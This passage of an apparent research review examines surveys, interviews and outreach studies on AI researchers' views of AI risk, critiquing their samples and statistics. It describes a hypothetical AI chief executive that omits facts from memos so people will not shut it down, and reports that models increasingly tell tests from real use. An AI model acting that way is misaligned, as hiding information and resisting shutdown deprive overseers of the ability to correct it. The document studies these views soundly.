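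AI Impacts has tried to keep researchers' views on AI risk from affecting who responds to its surveys. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it gave the authors' affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that risk was included. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

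People could also drop out once they see what the survey is about. In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would only have fallen from 47% to about 40%. Of the people who answered something, 95% finished. Dropout was higher in the 2022 wave, when only 73% finished.

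Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in 2023. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. Most of these traits had no significant association with people's answers about HLMI. Researchers in Asia responded slightly less often. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave higher catastrophe estimates, so this bias would lower the published risk figures. But comparing jobs, gender and citations can't show whether sceptics were less likely to respond than worried colleagues with the same background.

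The most convincing check uses how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal". Among those who said "a little" or "very little", AI Impacts found that the median was still 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were campaigning about extinction, so the 5% figure in 2023 did not result from an influx of committed campaigners. The check can't rule out that some sceptics declined to take part because they disliked the survey, as at least one well-known researcher did.

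The latest wave probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the authors expect this because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The direction of the bias isn't obvious. People at these companies know more about the newest systems, and some, like Coxon, say their colleagues are very frightened. But they also chose to build the technology and often own shares in it. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, which is a long time in this field.

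### What other surveys found

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. According to Grace and colleagues, Zhang's team contacted 2,652 people in 2019, and 524 (about 20%) took part. The median respondent gave a 2% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after. Both teams used the same five kinds of outcome and recruited from the same two conferences. Since the median differed this much between such similar surveys, the exact figure of 5% deserves little weight.

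Zhang and colleagues' median respondent also gave a 47% chance to the two good outcomes combined and 12% to the two bad ones. Other surveys have found similar optimism. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

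The UCL and AI Impacts surveys mostly agree that existential risk is not researchers' main concern, although people sometimes cite the UCL survey against AI Impacts. In answer to an open question, only 3% of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their main concern. In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

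AI Impacts argues that its method is better. It says the London team got a 4% response rate, excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, and doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge of a competing survey, but a 4% response rate leaves even more room for bias than 10%.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10%, unless people add more safeguards. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough series of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. This figure is not comparable to the 10% from AI Impacts, which concerns a different event.

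Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2024 wave, only 34% preferred slower progress, and another 34% preferred faster. But AI Impacts asked which speed of global progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and didn't offer stopping as an answer. Someone could be more optimistic about slower progress and still oppose every actual proposal to slow AI down, or the reverse. Researchers may also have changed their minds after two eventful years.

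Small polls add very little. A news outlet polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Even with a random sample of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it would be consistent with either 42% or 58% of the field agreeing with a statement. A low response rate would matter more, because people who answer a journalist during weeks of headlines about extinction may well have stronger views than people who don't.

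### Have researchers changed their minds?

In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance within 18 years, or by 2042, which is 19 years earlier.

That change could have happened without any researcher changing their mind. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time from researchers who have published recently, and that group changes between surveys. Suppose 1,000 researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 5% on average, and over several years 1,000 newcomers join them whose average is 15%. The field's average rises to 10% even though nobody has changed their estimate. Researchers can also change their minds in opposite directions and leave the average the same.

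A real change of mind seems more likely for the jump between 2022 and 2023. The waves were about fourteen months apart, which leaves little time for turnover, and ChatGPT came out in between. Grace and colleagues also checked whether the extra venues had caused the shift, and found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. Turnover could explain much more over the eight years from 2016 to 2024.

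To follow individuals over time, investigators have to survey the same people again, as expert forecasting panels do. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also forecasts measurable near-term results. Even with such a panel, researchers who moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047 became more accurate only if it arrives before about 2053.

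Respondents to later AI Impacts surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey. This is partly an artefact, because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI may already have mastered, and respondents could only choose future dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

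Attitudes to safety research have changed more steadily. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. The share rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't be the main cause.

### Do the answers measure more than a mood?

Some researchers think surveys shouldn't ask for these numbers at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions are written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and they don't have to defend their predictions. On this view, a catastrophe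 estimate roughly measures how uneasy a respondent feels about AI when they take the survey.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people with less email are more likely to respond. The citation data support her suspicion, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to people's estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

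Critics also object to the surveys' funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They associate AI Impacts' funders with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts answers that such funding is easy to get, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Grace has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. This doesn't prove that the questions are neutral, but critics can read them, and the anonymised data from 2022 and 2023 are public.

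The answers look more like uncertainty than gloom. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The average estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell in the year of ChatGPT and the open letters about AI risk, so the answers didn't simply follow the headlines either. But many people probably answer 5% to mean that they can't rule an outcome out, which is far from a measurement of the risk.

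AI Impacts accepts much of this. It describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. But it points out that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that thousands of answers show this to be false. This seems right, and would be even if the true share giving at least 10% were 28%. The group also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to regulate or rush a technology involves a bet on what it will do.

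Dietterich wants funders to pay for careful research into each risk and benefit instead. AI Impacts similarly would rather people respond to its figures with urgent, more dedicated analysis than act on them as exact numbers.

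## What researchers know of the arguments and think their colleagues believe

The AI Impacts surveys record what researchers believe about advanced AI, but not whether they know the arguments for worrying about it or what they think their colleagues believe. Explaining the arguments might settle much of the dispute if sceptics have never heard them, and publishing researchers' actual views might help if they misjudge each other's views. Two smaller surveys provide some evidence on these possibilities.

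### Guessing what colleagues think

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They modelled the survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, on surveys of philosophers. Respondents agreed or disagreed, fully or weakly, with each of 32 contentious statements. They also guessed what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. These guesses are sociological beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one's colleagues believe.

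Michael and colleagues calculated the average guess by counting each range as its midpoint, so 0–20% became 10%. The table uses figures from the peer-reviewed version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). The first five rows are the statements with the largest gaps. The other four are about major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined because some respondents would have objected to any definition.

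| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 86% | 64% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 25% | 47% |
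| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

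Much of the gap in each of the first five rows could come from NLP researchers not knowing their colleagues' views, rather than from shared false beliefs about them. Michael and colleagues point out that people who aren't sure tend to guess near the middle, and this alone can produce large gaps. Suppose 90% of a field agrees with a statement. Half the respondents know this, and the other half pick a range at random. The average guess will be 70%, although the respondents share no false belief. In all five rows, the average guess lies between the true figure and 50%, as it would if some respondents were guessing.

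It can't explain the guesses about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that structures from linguistic theory would be necessary to solve some important problems, but the average guess was 38%. And 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science, while the average guess was 42%. Here people really did seem to underestimate their colleagues' faith in linguistics, perhaps because the enthusiasts for scaling were louder on social media.

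Individual respondents were bad at guessing their colleagues' views. Someone who chose 40–60% for every statement would have been off by about 17 percentage points on average. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their guesses, and every group did worse than that. The best group was off by 18.5 points, and the worst, the 5% who said they were completely confident, was off by 20.9. Averaging respondents' guesses reduced the error to about 12 points because individual errors partly cancelled out.

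### Who answered, and what they meant

Michael and colleagues wanted to survey people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (5%) completed the survey. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in academia, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

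Pollsters often correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues chose not to, because they had reliable figures for the makeup of the association's membership but not of their target group. Weighting would also have given great influence to about 26 people from Asia and the Pacific, who may not have been typical of researchers there.

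A skewed sample also affects the comparison between guesses and actual views, because respondents guessed the views of the whole field and Michael and colleagues had only the views of the people who replied. This could explain some of the gaps, but probably not the one about other sciences. Respondents from industry were less keen on the idea than academics, but 68% of them still agreed, well above the average guess of 53%.

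The average guess about catastrophe was almost exactly right. The average guesses for the two statements about AGI were also close, but that is less impressive because the average of random guesses would have missed by only seven or eight points. The metasurvey therefore gives little support to the idea that NLP researchers as a group misjudged how many of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Individuals may still have been badly wrong. When asked how many of their colleagues thought governments should regulate NLP, for example, respondents guessed 35% on average and the true figure was 41%, but 31% of them guessed that less than a fifth of the field would agree.

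The 36% who agreed that catastrophe was plausible didn't all mean the same thing, because "plausible" can mean anything from "possible" to "likely". Some respondents found the statement ridiculous because they thought nobody would put an AI system in charge of launching missiles, while others thought a mistaken warning from a minor system could be enough to cause a catastrophe in a tense situation. Some said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war. Of all respondents, 23% agreed about catastrophe but still expected future NLP research to do more good than harm.

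Guesses about what colleagues believe might in theory help show which view is correct. In 2017, the psychologist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues proposed picking the answer that is more popular than people predict. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, many people say yes, and those who know better expect most others to get it wrong. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than predicted. By this rule, the NLP researchers were right that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution. But Michael and colleagues warn against treating such answers as true, since the method has had more mixed results with predictions about the future. It also works badly if people guess near 50% when unsure, because then nearly every majority view looks surprisingly popular.

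### Similar surveys since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the metasurvey, which was done before ChatGPT was released, but later researchers have borrowed parts of its design. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) got complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current language systems were intelligent. Following the metasurvey, Højer and colleagues also asked respondents how far they thought other researchers in their field shared their notion of intelligence.

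Experts sometimes predict their own group's views quite well. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked four groups of experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own) ten years after the first one existed. It also asked them to predict their own group's median answer. AI researchers and policy experts predicted 53.9% on average, and their median was 57.5%. Specialists in digital minds had the largest error, 8.4 points. All four groups guessed too low, but none of the errors was statistically significant.

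Alignment researchers may misjudge each other more. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 of them (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). The respondents mostly saw no necessary conflict between alignment work and making AI more capable, but they predicted that their community would see one. They also overestimated how much the community valued intelligence compared with skills such as collaboration. The first mistake could, for example, lead a researcher to turn down a useful project because she expects her peers to disapprove.

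### What Field's respondents knew

Field wanted to know whether AI experts had heard of the ideas behind concern about AI risk. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, along with around 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. About 10%, or 111 people, responded. Most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where he did the study.

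Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and about 16% knew a little about it. Field's abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

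The survey's familiarity questions probably overstate how many researchers have never met the argument for instrumental convergence, because someone can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data, though many of them presumably do this at work every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. More than twice as many people agreed with that statement as knew the term well or fairly well.

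Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and he sees two worldviews in their answers. People who hold the "AI as a controllable tool" view think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who hold the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect future systems to have drives for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended towards the tool view.

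These beliefs tend to go together, but people don't necessarily fall into two camps. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A person can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously. When Michael and colleagues looked for camps among NLP researchers, the strongest pattern they found, running from enthusiasm for scaling to doubt about it, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in answers.

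The 77% is also weaker evidence that researchers worry about extinction than it may seem, because "catastrophic risks" can include terrorists using AI, and a researcher could agree because concern seems like part of being responsible. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so researchers showed much more goodwill towards safety work than agreement about how dangerous AI is.

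### Four short readings

Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read (three warnings and an ordinary news story), then had them rate the nine statements again. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

People became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any one passage. He suggests that this supports the idea that people's worldviews are robust, and that people may be defensive or find it hard to change their minds.

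The experiment was too small to show that. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale. With 22 people in each group, the difference between two groups' averages after reading has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point, which would be a lot for under five minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but only if people answer consistently. Bill Joy's passage was also mainly about technologies other than AI. So the result rules out very large effects but is only weak evidence about whether a good explanation of the risk would change a researcher's mind.

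### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". The main evidence is that participants who knew the safety terms were less sceptical. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

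The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, although Field calls the relationship strong in his conclusion. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicted the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in agreement. With 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40.

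Safety researchers may account for much of even this weak correlation. There were probably only seven of them, since all their published averages are multiples of one-seventh. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, compared with 3.13 for all respondents. If they also knew instrumental convergence well, as people in their job should, a rough calculation suggests that these seven could produce more than half of the correlation. It would then mostly reflect the unsurprising fact that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without them.

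The gap on turning off AI would shrink less if these seven people were left out. Their average was too low for any of them to have agreed with that statement. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the familiar group's agreement from 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. But that group would then have only about 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

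Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about them. Many of the safety researchers, for instance, had chosen to join a fellowship on AI safety. Worried friends could also lead someone both to learn the terms and to worry.

Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for some of this scepticism, but not much of it. In the much bigger AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates of catastrophe that were similar to other respondents' or slightly higher. Some of Field's sceptics also had specific objections, which may be wrong but which definitions of unfamiliar terms wouldn't answer. One wrote that language models have no intrinsic motivations, and another compared forecasts of rapid progress to naive extrapolation from Moore's law, the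 long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a different explanation. It argues that most machine-learning researchers assume things usually turn out fine and see no need to change anything without overwhelming evidence to the contrary, rather than firmly believing that AI will go well. This fits the many people in Field's survey who approve of concern but call the risks overstated. It also resembles Soares and Xing's dispute over the standard of proof. If the essay is right, sceptics could learn every term on Field's list and still want more evidence. But the essay gives one observer's impression of the field, and nobody has tested its explanation against the unfamiliarity explanation.

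An experiment could test whether unfamiliarity with the arguments causes some of researchers' scepticism about AI risk. Investigators would teach a random half of a large group of researchers about instrumental convergence and the best objections to it, then check that they could explain both. If the taught half was still more worried than the other half months later, unfamiliarity would have contributed to their scepticism, though this alone would not show that their new views were more accurate.

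### What publishing the answers could do

Researchers waste effort when they misjudge what their colleagues believe, according to Michael et al. A young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. Others spend pages defending a claim that most of their readers already accept, or build an argument on a premise that half of them reject. Publishing the actual figures could correct these misjudgments. In the metasurvey, 58% of respondents thought AGI should be a priority and 42% didn't, so an NLP researcher writing in 2022 could learn not to treat it as either an obvious priority or obvious nonsense.

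Publishing the figures can help even when the average guess is right. Many individual respondents were far off, and those who guessed correctly had no way to know it. Once the figures are public, researchers can raise the subject without first finding out who is sympathetic.

There is very little evidence that this happens. Michael and colleagues did not check later whether their respondents' guesses had improved or whether anyone had changed research topic. One reader commented online that the results surprised them because they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously and more to believe in scaling. This is the intended effect, but someone interested enough to comment may not be typical of readers.

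A repeat of the metasurvey could test the idea with little extra work. Investigators could show half of the respondents the earlier results before asking everyone to guess their colleagues' current views. Comparing the two groups' guesses would show whether old figures make people more accurate, which isn't certain in a field that changes this fast. Investigators could also ask both groups, some months later, whether they had discussed AI risk at work, to learn whether seeing the figures affects how people talk about it.

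Publishing the percentage of a community that holds each view could also make its beliefs about AI itself less accurate if researchers deferred to those figures, as people do in an information cascade. Publishing people's reasons alongside the percentages would reduce this danger.

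## Conversations with researchers and tests of reading material

Researchers can explain their views much more fully in a conversation than on a questionnaire. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers individually and asked what they thought of two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. The interviews took place eight months before ChatGPT's release, so the interviewees' forecasts are badly out of date, but LeCun and other sceptics still make some of the same objections. Gates also asked whether the conversation had changed anything, which makes the interviews an early, rough test of whether talking to researchers about AI risk has any effect.

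According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered money for a conversation about how researchers see AI and its future, and didn't mention AI safety. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited replied, and thought the low response rate had favoured friendly people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money. Doctoral students made up 38 of the 97, and 57 worked in the United States.

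### An AI chief executive

Gates began with open-ended questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked whether AI would ever have the mental abilities to replace people in all current jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said it would, but only 32% of them thought this might happen within 50 years.

Next, Gates asked them to imagine an AI system running a company. The owner tells the system to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into a mathematical objective that a machine can optimise. According to the argument, a highly intelligent system will therefore fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous.

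In the other argument, the same system notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. People decide whether to approve each big plan after reading a one-page memo, so the system leaves out the facts that would make them object. Nobody gave it a desire to survive, so this is a case of instrumental convergence.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument (60%). Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, and the figures depend heavily on that rule. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If the team had counted those 58 as rejecting the argument, at most 39% would have counted as accepting it. One assistant did most of the coding, and nobody double-checked all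 of it.

### What researchers objected to

One of the most common objections to the alignment argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had met this view often enough to write a response in *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021). His imaginary sceptic thinks that a powerful enough model will learn the difference between human smiles and human wellbeing. The usual reply is that a system, like a swindler, can know what people want and still pursue something else.

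Other interviewees expected companies to test AI systems and fix any faults before releasing them. That expectation was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, which might limit how bad the problem could be with AI. But that limit holds only if AI systems don't become much more powerful than people, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

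In response to both arguments, interviewees often said that nobody would give a powerful system such a dangerous objective. Many also expected people or other AI systems to monitor it and prevent it from resisting shutdown. Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse of AI, and 11 thought humanity faced worse large-scale risks. One interviewee found GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, too incoherent to be frightening. A reader of the transcript replied that companies would presumably make models more coherent, because incoherence makes them less capable.

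These conversations were much less tidy than the list of objections suggests. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), Gates talks to an anonymous computational neuroscientist who says they "completely agree" with the alignment argument, but mainly because they think a company or society could never agree on the objective, which is a problem with people more than with machines. On the shutdown argument, they first say that everything depends on the objective, and that it would be ridiculous to make a robot chief executive maximise profit instead of happiness. They then add that simple objectives have pathological results in large, complex systems. Someone coding that answer could reasonably mark it as either valid or invalid.

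The neuroscientist had never heard of AI alignment. They said they would need to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years before working on it. At the end of the interview, they said they had enjoyed it but hadn't particularly changed their mind. They could accept much of the argument and still have other priorities.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain most of the scepticism among the interviewees, because many rejected the alignment argument right after hearing it and many others already knew about the field. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Among the roughly 57 people who didn't know the term "AI alignment", 30 (53%) called the argument valid once Gates had explained it. The share was only slightly higher, at a little over 60%, among those who knew the term.

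People's research areas seemed to matter more. 57% of computer vision researchers never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 18% of those in areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, though.

### What changed afterwards

Towards the end of the interview, Gates asked some people whether they had changed their minds about anything. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs or led them to take any new action at work. In the same email, Gates asked for permission to publish their transcripts. Gates didn't contact the other 11, who had already given permission.

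| Question | Answered | Said yes | Share | Share of all 97 if everyone else would have said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed your mind during the interview? | 58 | 24 | 41% | 25% |
| Lasting effect on your beliefs? | 82 | 42 | 51% | 43% |
| New action at work? | 82 | 12 | 15% | 12% |

The 41% figure is probably too high for the whole group. Gates asked this question explicitly only in later interviews, and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. The follow-up figures don't have this problem, because 95% of the people Gates emailed replied.

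A different weakness of the follow-up is that it had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have reported a lasting effect after an equally pleasant conversation about an unrelated topic. They were also replying to Gates, who had interviewed them. This could produce a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the investigator hopes to hear. In the *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, Gates argued back when the neuroscientist doubted that scaling up current methods would work, praised the neuroscientist as "ahead of the game" on human values, and, when asked afterwards, identified as part of the AI alignment community. Other interviewees could probably guess that Gates belonged to that community.

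A "lasting effect" could also mean either that someone became more worried or that they found the arguments so weak that they stopped worrying. People who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than the rest (about 60%). Of the 19 people who said during the interview that they hadn't changed their mind, seven later reported a lasting effect. For some people, the phrase may just have meant that they kept thinking about the conversation.

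Interviewees' answers about timing give a little evidence of which way they changed their minds. Thirty said that AI would never be able to do all human jobs, but nine of them also gave a date when it would. Gates's team checked four of these transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, so these four had probably moved towards Gates's view. That doesn't show that the dates they gave were any good.

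The 12 new actions are hard to interpret because people answered only yes or no, and an action could be anything from reading a paper to starting a new project. Thirteen people had said they might be interested in alignment research, but none of the 11 who replied to the follow-up reported a new action. With so few people, this would happen by chance about one time in six, but it's still a reason not to treat interest expressed to a friendly interviewer as a sign of what people will do.

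### Which readings researchers liked

An essay can reach thousands more people than an hour of one-on-one conversation. In a pilot study, Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns asked randomly selected authors from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to rate eight introductions to AI safety. Participants read or watched the pieces in the same order, and about 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

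*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked highest on all three ratings. A talk by Gates at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, on the findings from the interviews came next, along with an essay by Sam Bowman aimed at researchers in natural language processing. Schulman's piece and an essay by Stuart Russell were in the middle. A talk by Paul Christiano and an essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last.

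The raters preferred technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers for their peers. In their comments they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists. People who are already worried about AI therefore seem to be poor judges of what other researchers want to read.

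But the best-liked pieces may be the ones with the least about extreme risk. Several readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that the risk exists. A researcher could agree with everything Steinhardt wrote without changing their work. The raters may therefore have disliked the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic, in which case a more technical essay with the same conclusion might do no better.

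Gates's talk is a counterexample. It spends 48 minutes on alignment and existential risk and still ranked near the top. However, the raters probably knew that Gates was running the study, and Gates hadn't paid them yet. Gates doubts that this mattered much, because the raters were happy to criticise the materials. The authors' reputations may also have affected the ratings. One reader suggested putting famous researchers' names on the unpopular essays to see whether the ratings would rise.

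The pilot can't show whether any of the pieces changed anyone's mind, because Gates and Burns didn't ask about that. Field did ask, but found no significant effect. Everyone in the pilot also saw the eight pieces in the same order, so an early piece could have affected people's reactions to later ones.

Some readers also worried about how people would use the results. One was alarmed by choosing arguments because they are well received, since people can promote a false conclusion the same way. Another replied that starting with uncontroversial points gets researchers to think about the subject while leaving them free to disagree, and said they would welcome the same approach from sceptics. That seems fair as long as the researchers eventually hear the controversial conclusion and the best case against it, because they can't judge the argument from the agreeable parts alone.

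### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a small nonprofit that helped experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers get involved in AI safety. Its early funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also funded AI Impacts. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose staff had one-to-one calls with 311 people. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and only 4% of people had more than one.

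In its closing announcement, Arkose reported that 78% of participants said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of participants gave feedback, so those who said this were about 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered straight after the call, before they had time to do anything. In an earlier update, Arkose described the question as how much people thought the call would change their involvement, which makes the answers predictions.

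Many participants were already interested. Arkose found 179 of the 311 by emailing conference authors, and most of the others were referred or applied themselves. In a funding appeal, Arkose estimated that 46% of the people it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety, and that another 25% were sympathetic but largely unfamiliar with it. A call could help someone who already wanted a job in the field move toward one faster without changing their beliefs about AI.

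The calls covered much more than arguments about risk. Staff told researchers that AI safety is a serious field with papers at top conferences and support from funders, and they often told professors about open grants. This may get more people working on safety, but a professor who applies for a grant doesn't necessarily understand the risk any better. Arkose published a chart of what people said they had done six months after their call, but withheld specific successes to protect participants' privacy.

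Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of funding. The closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked, since funders mostly gave no reasons. Arkose guessed they may have worried that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. Feedback from participants would miss most of that harm, because only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded. The published results don't cover how the emails affected everyone else.

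### A better trial

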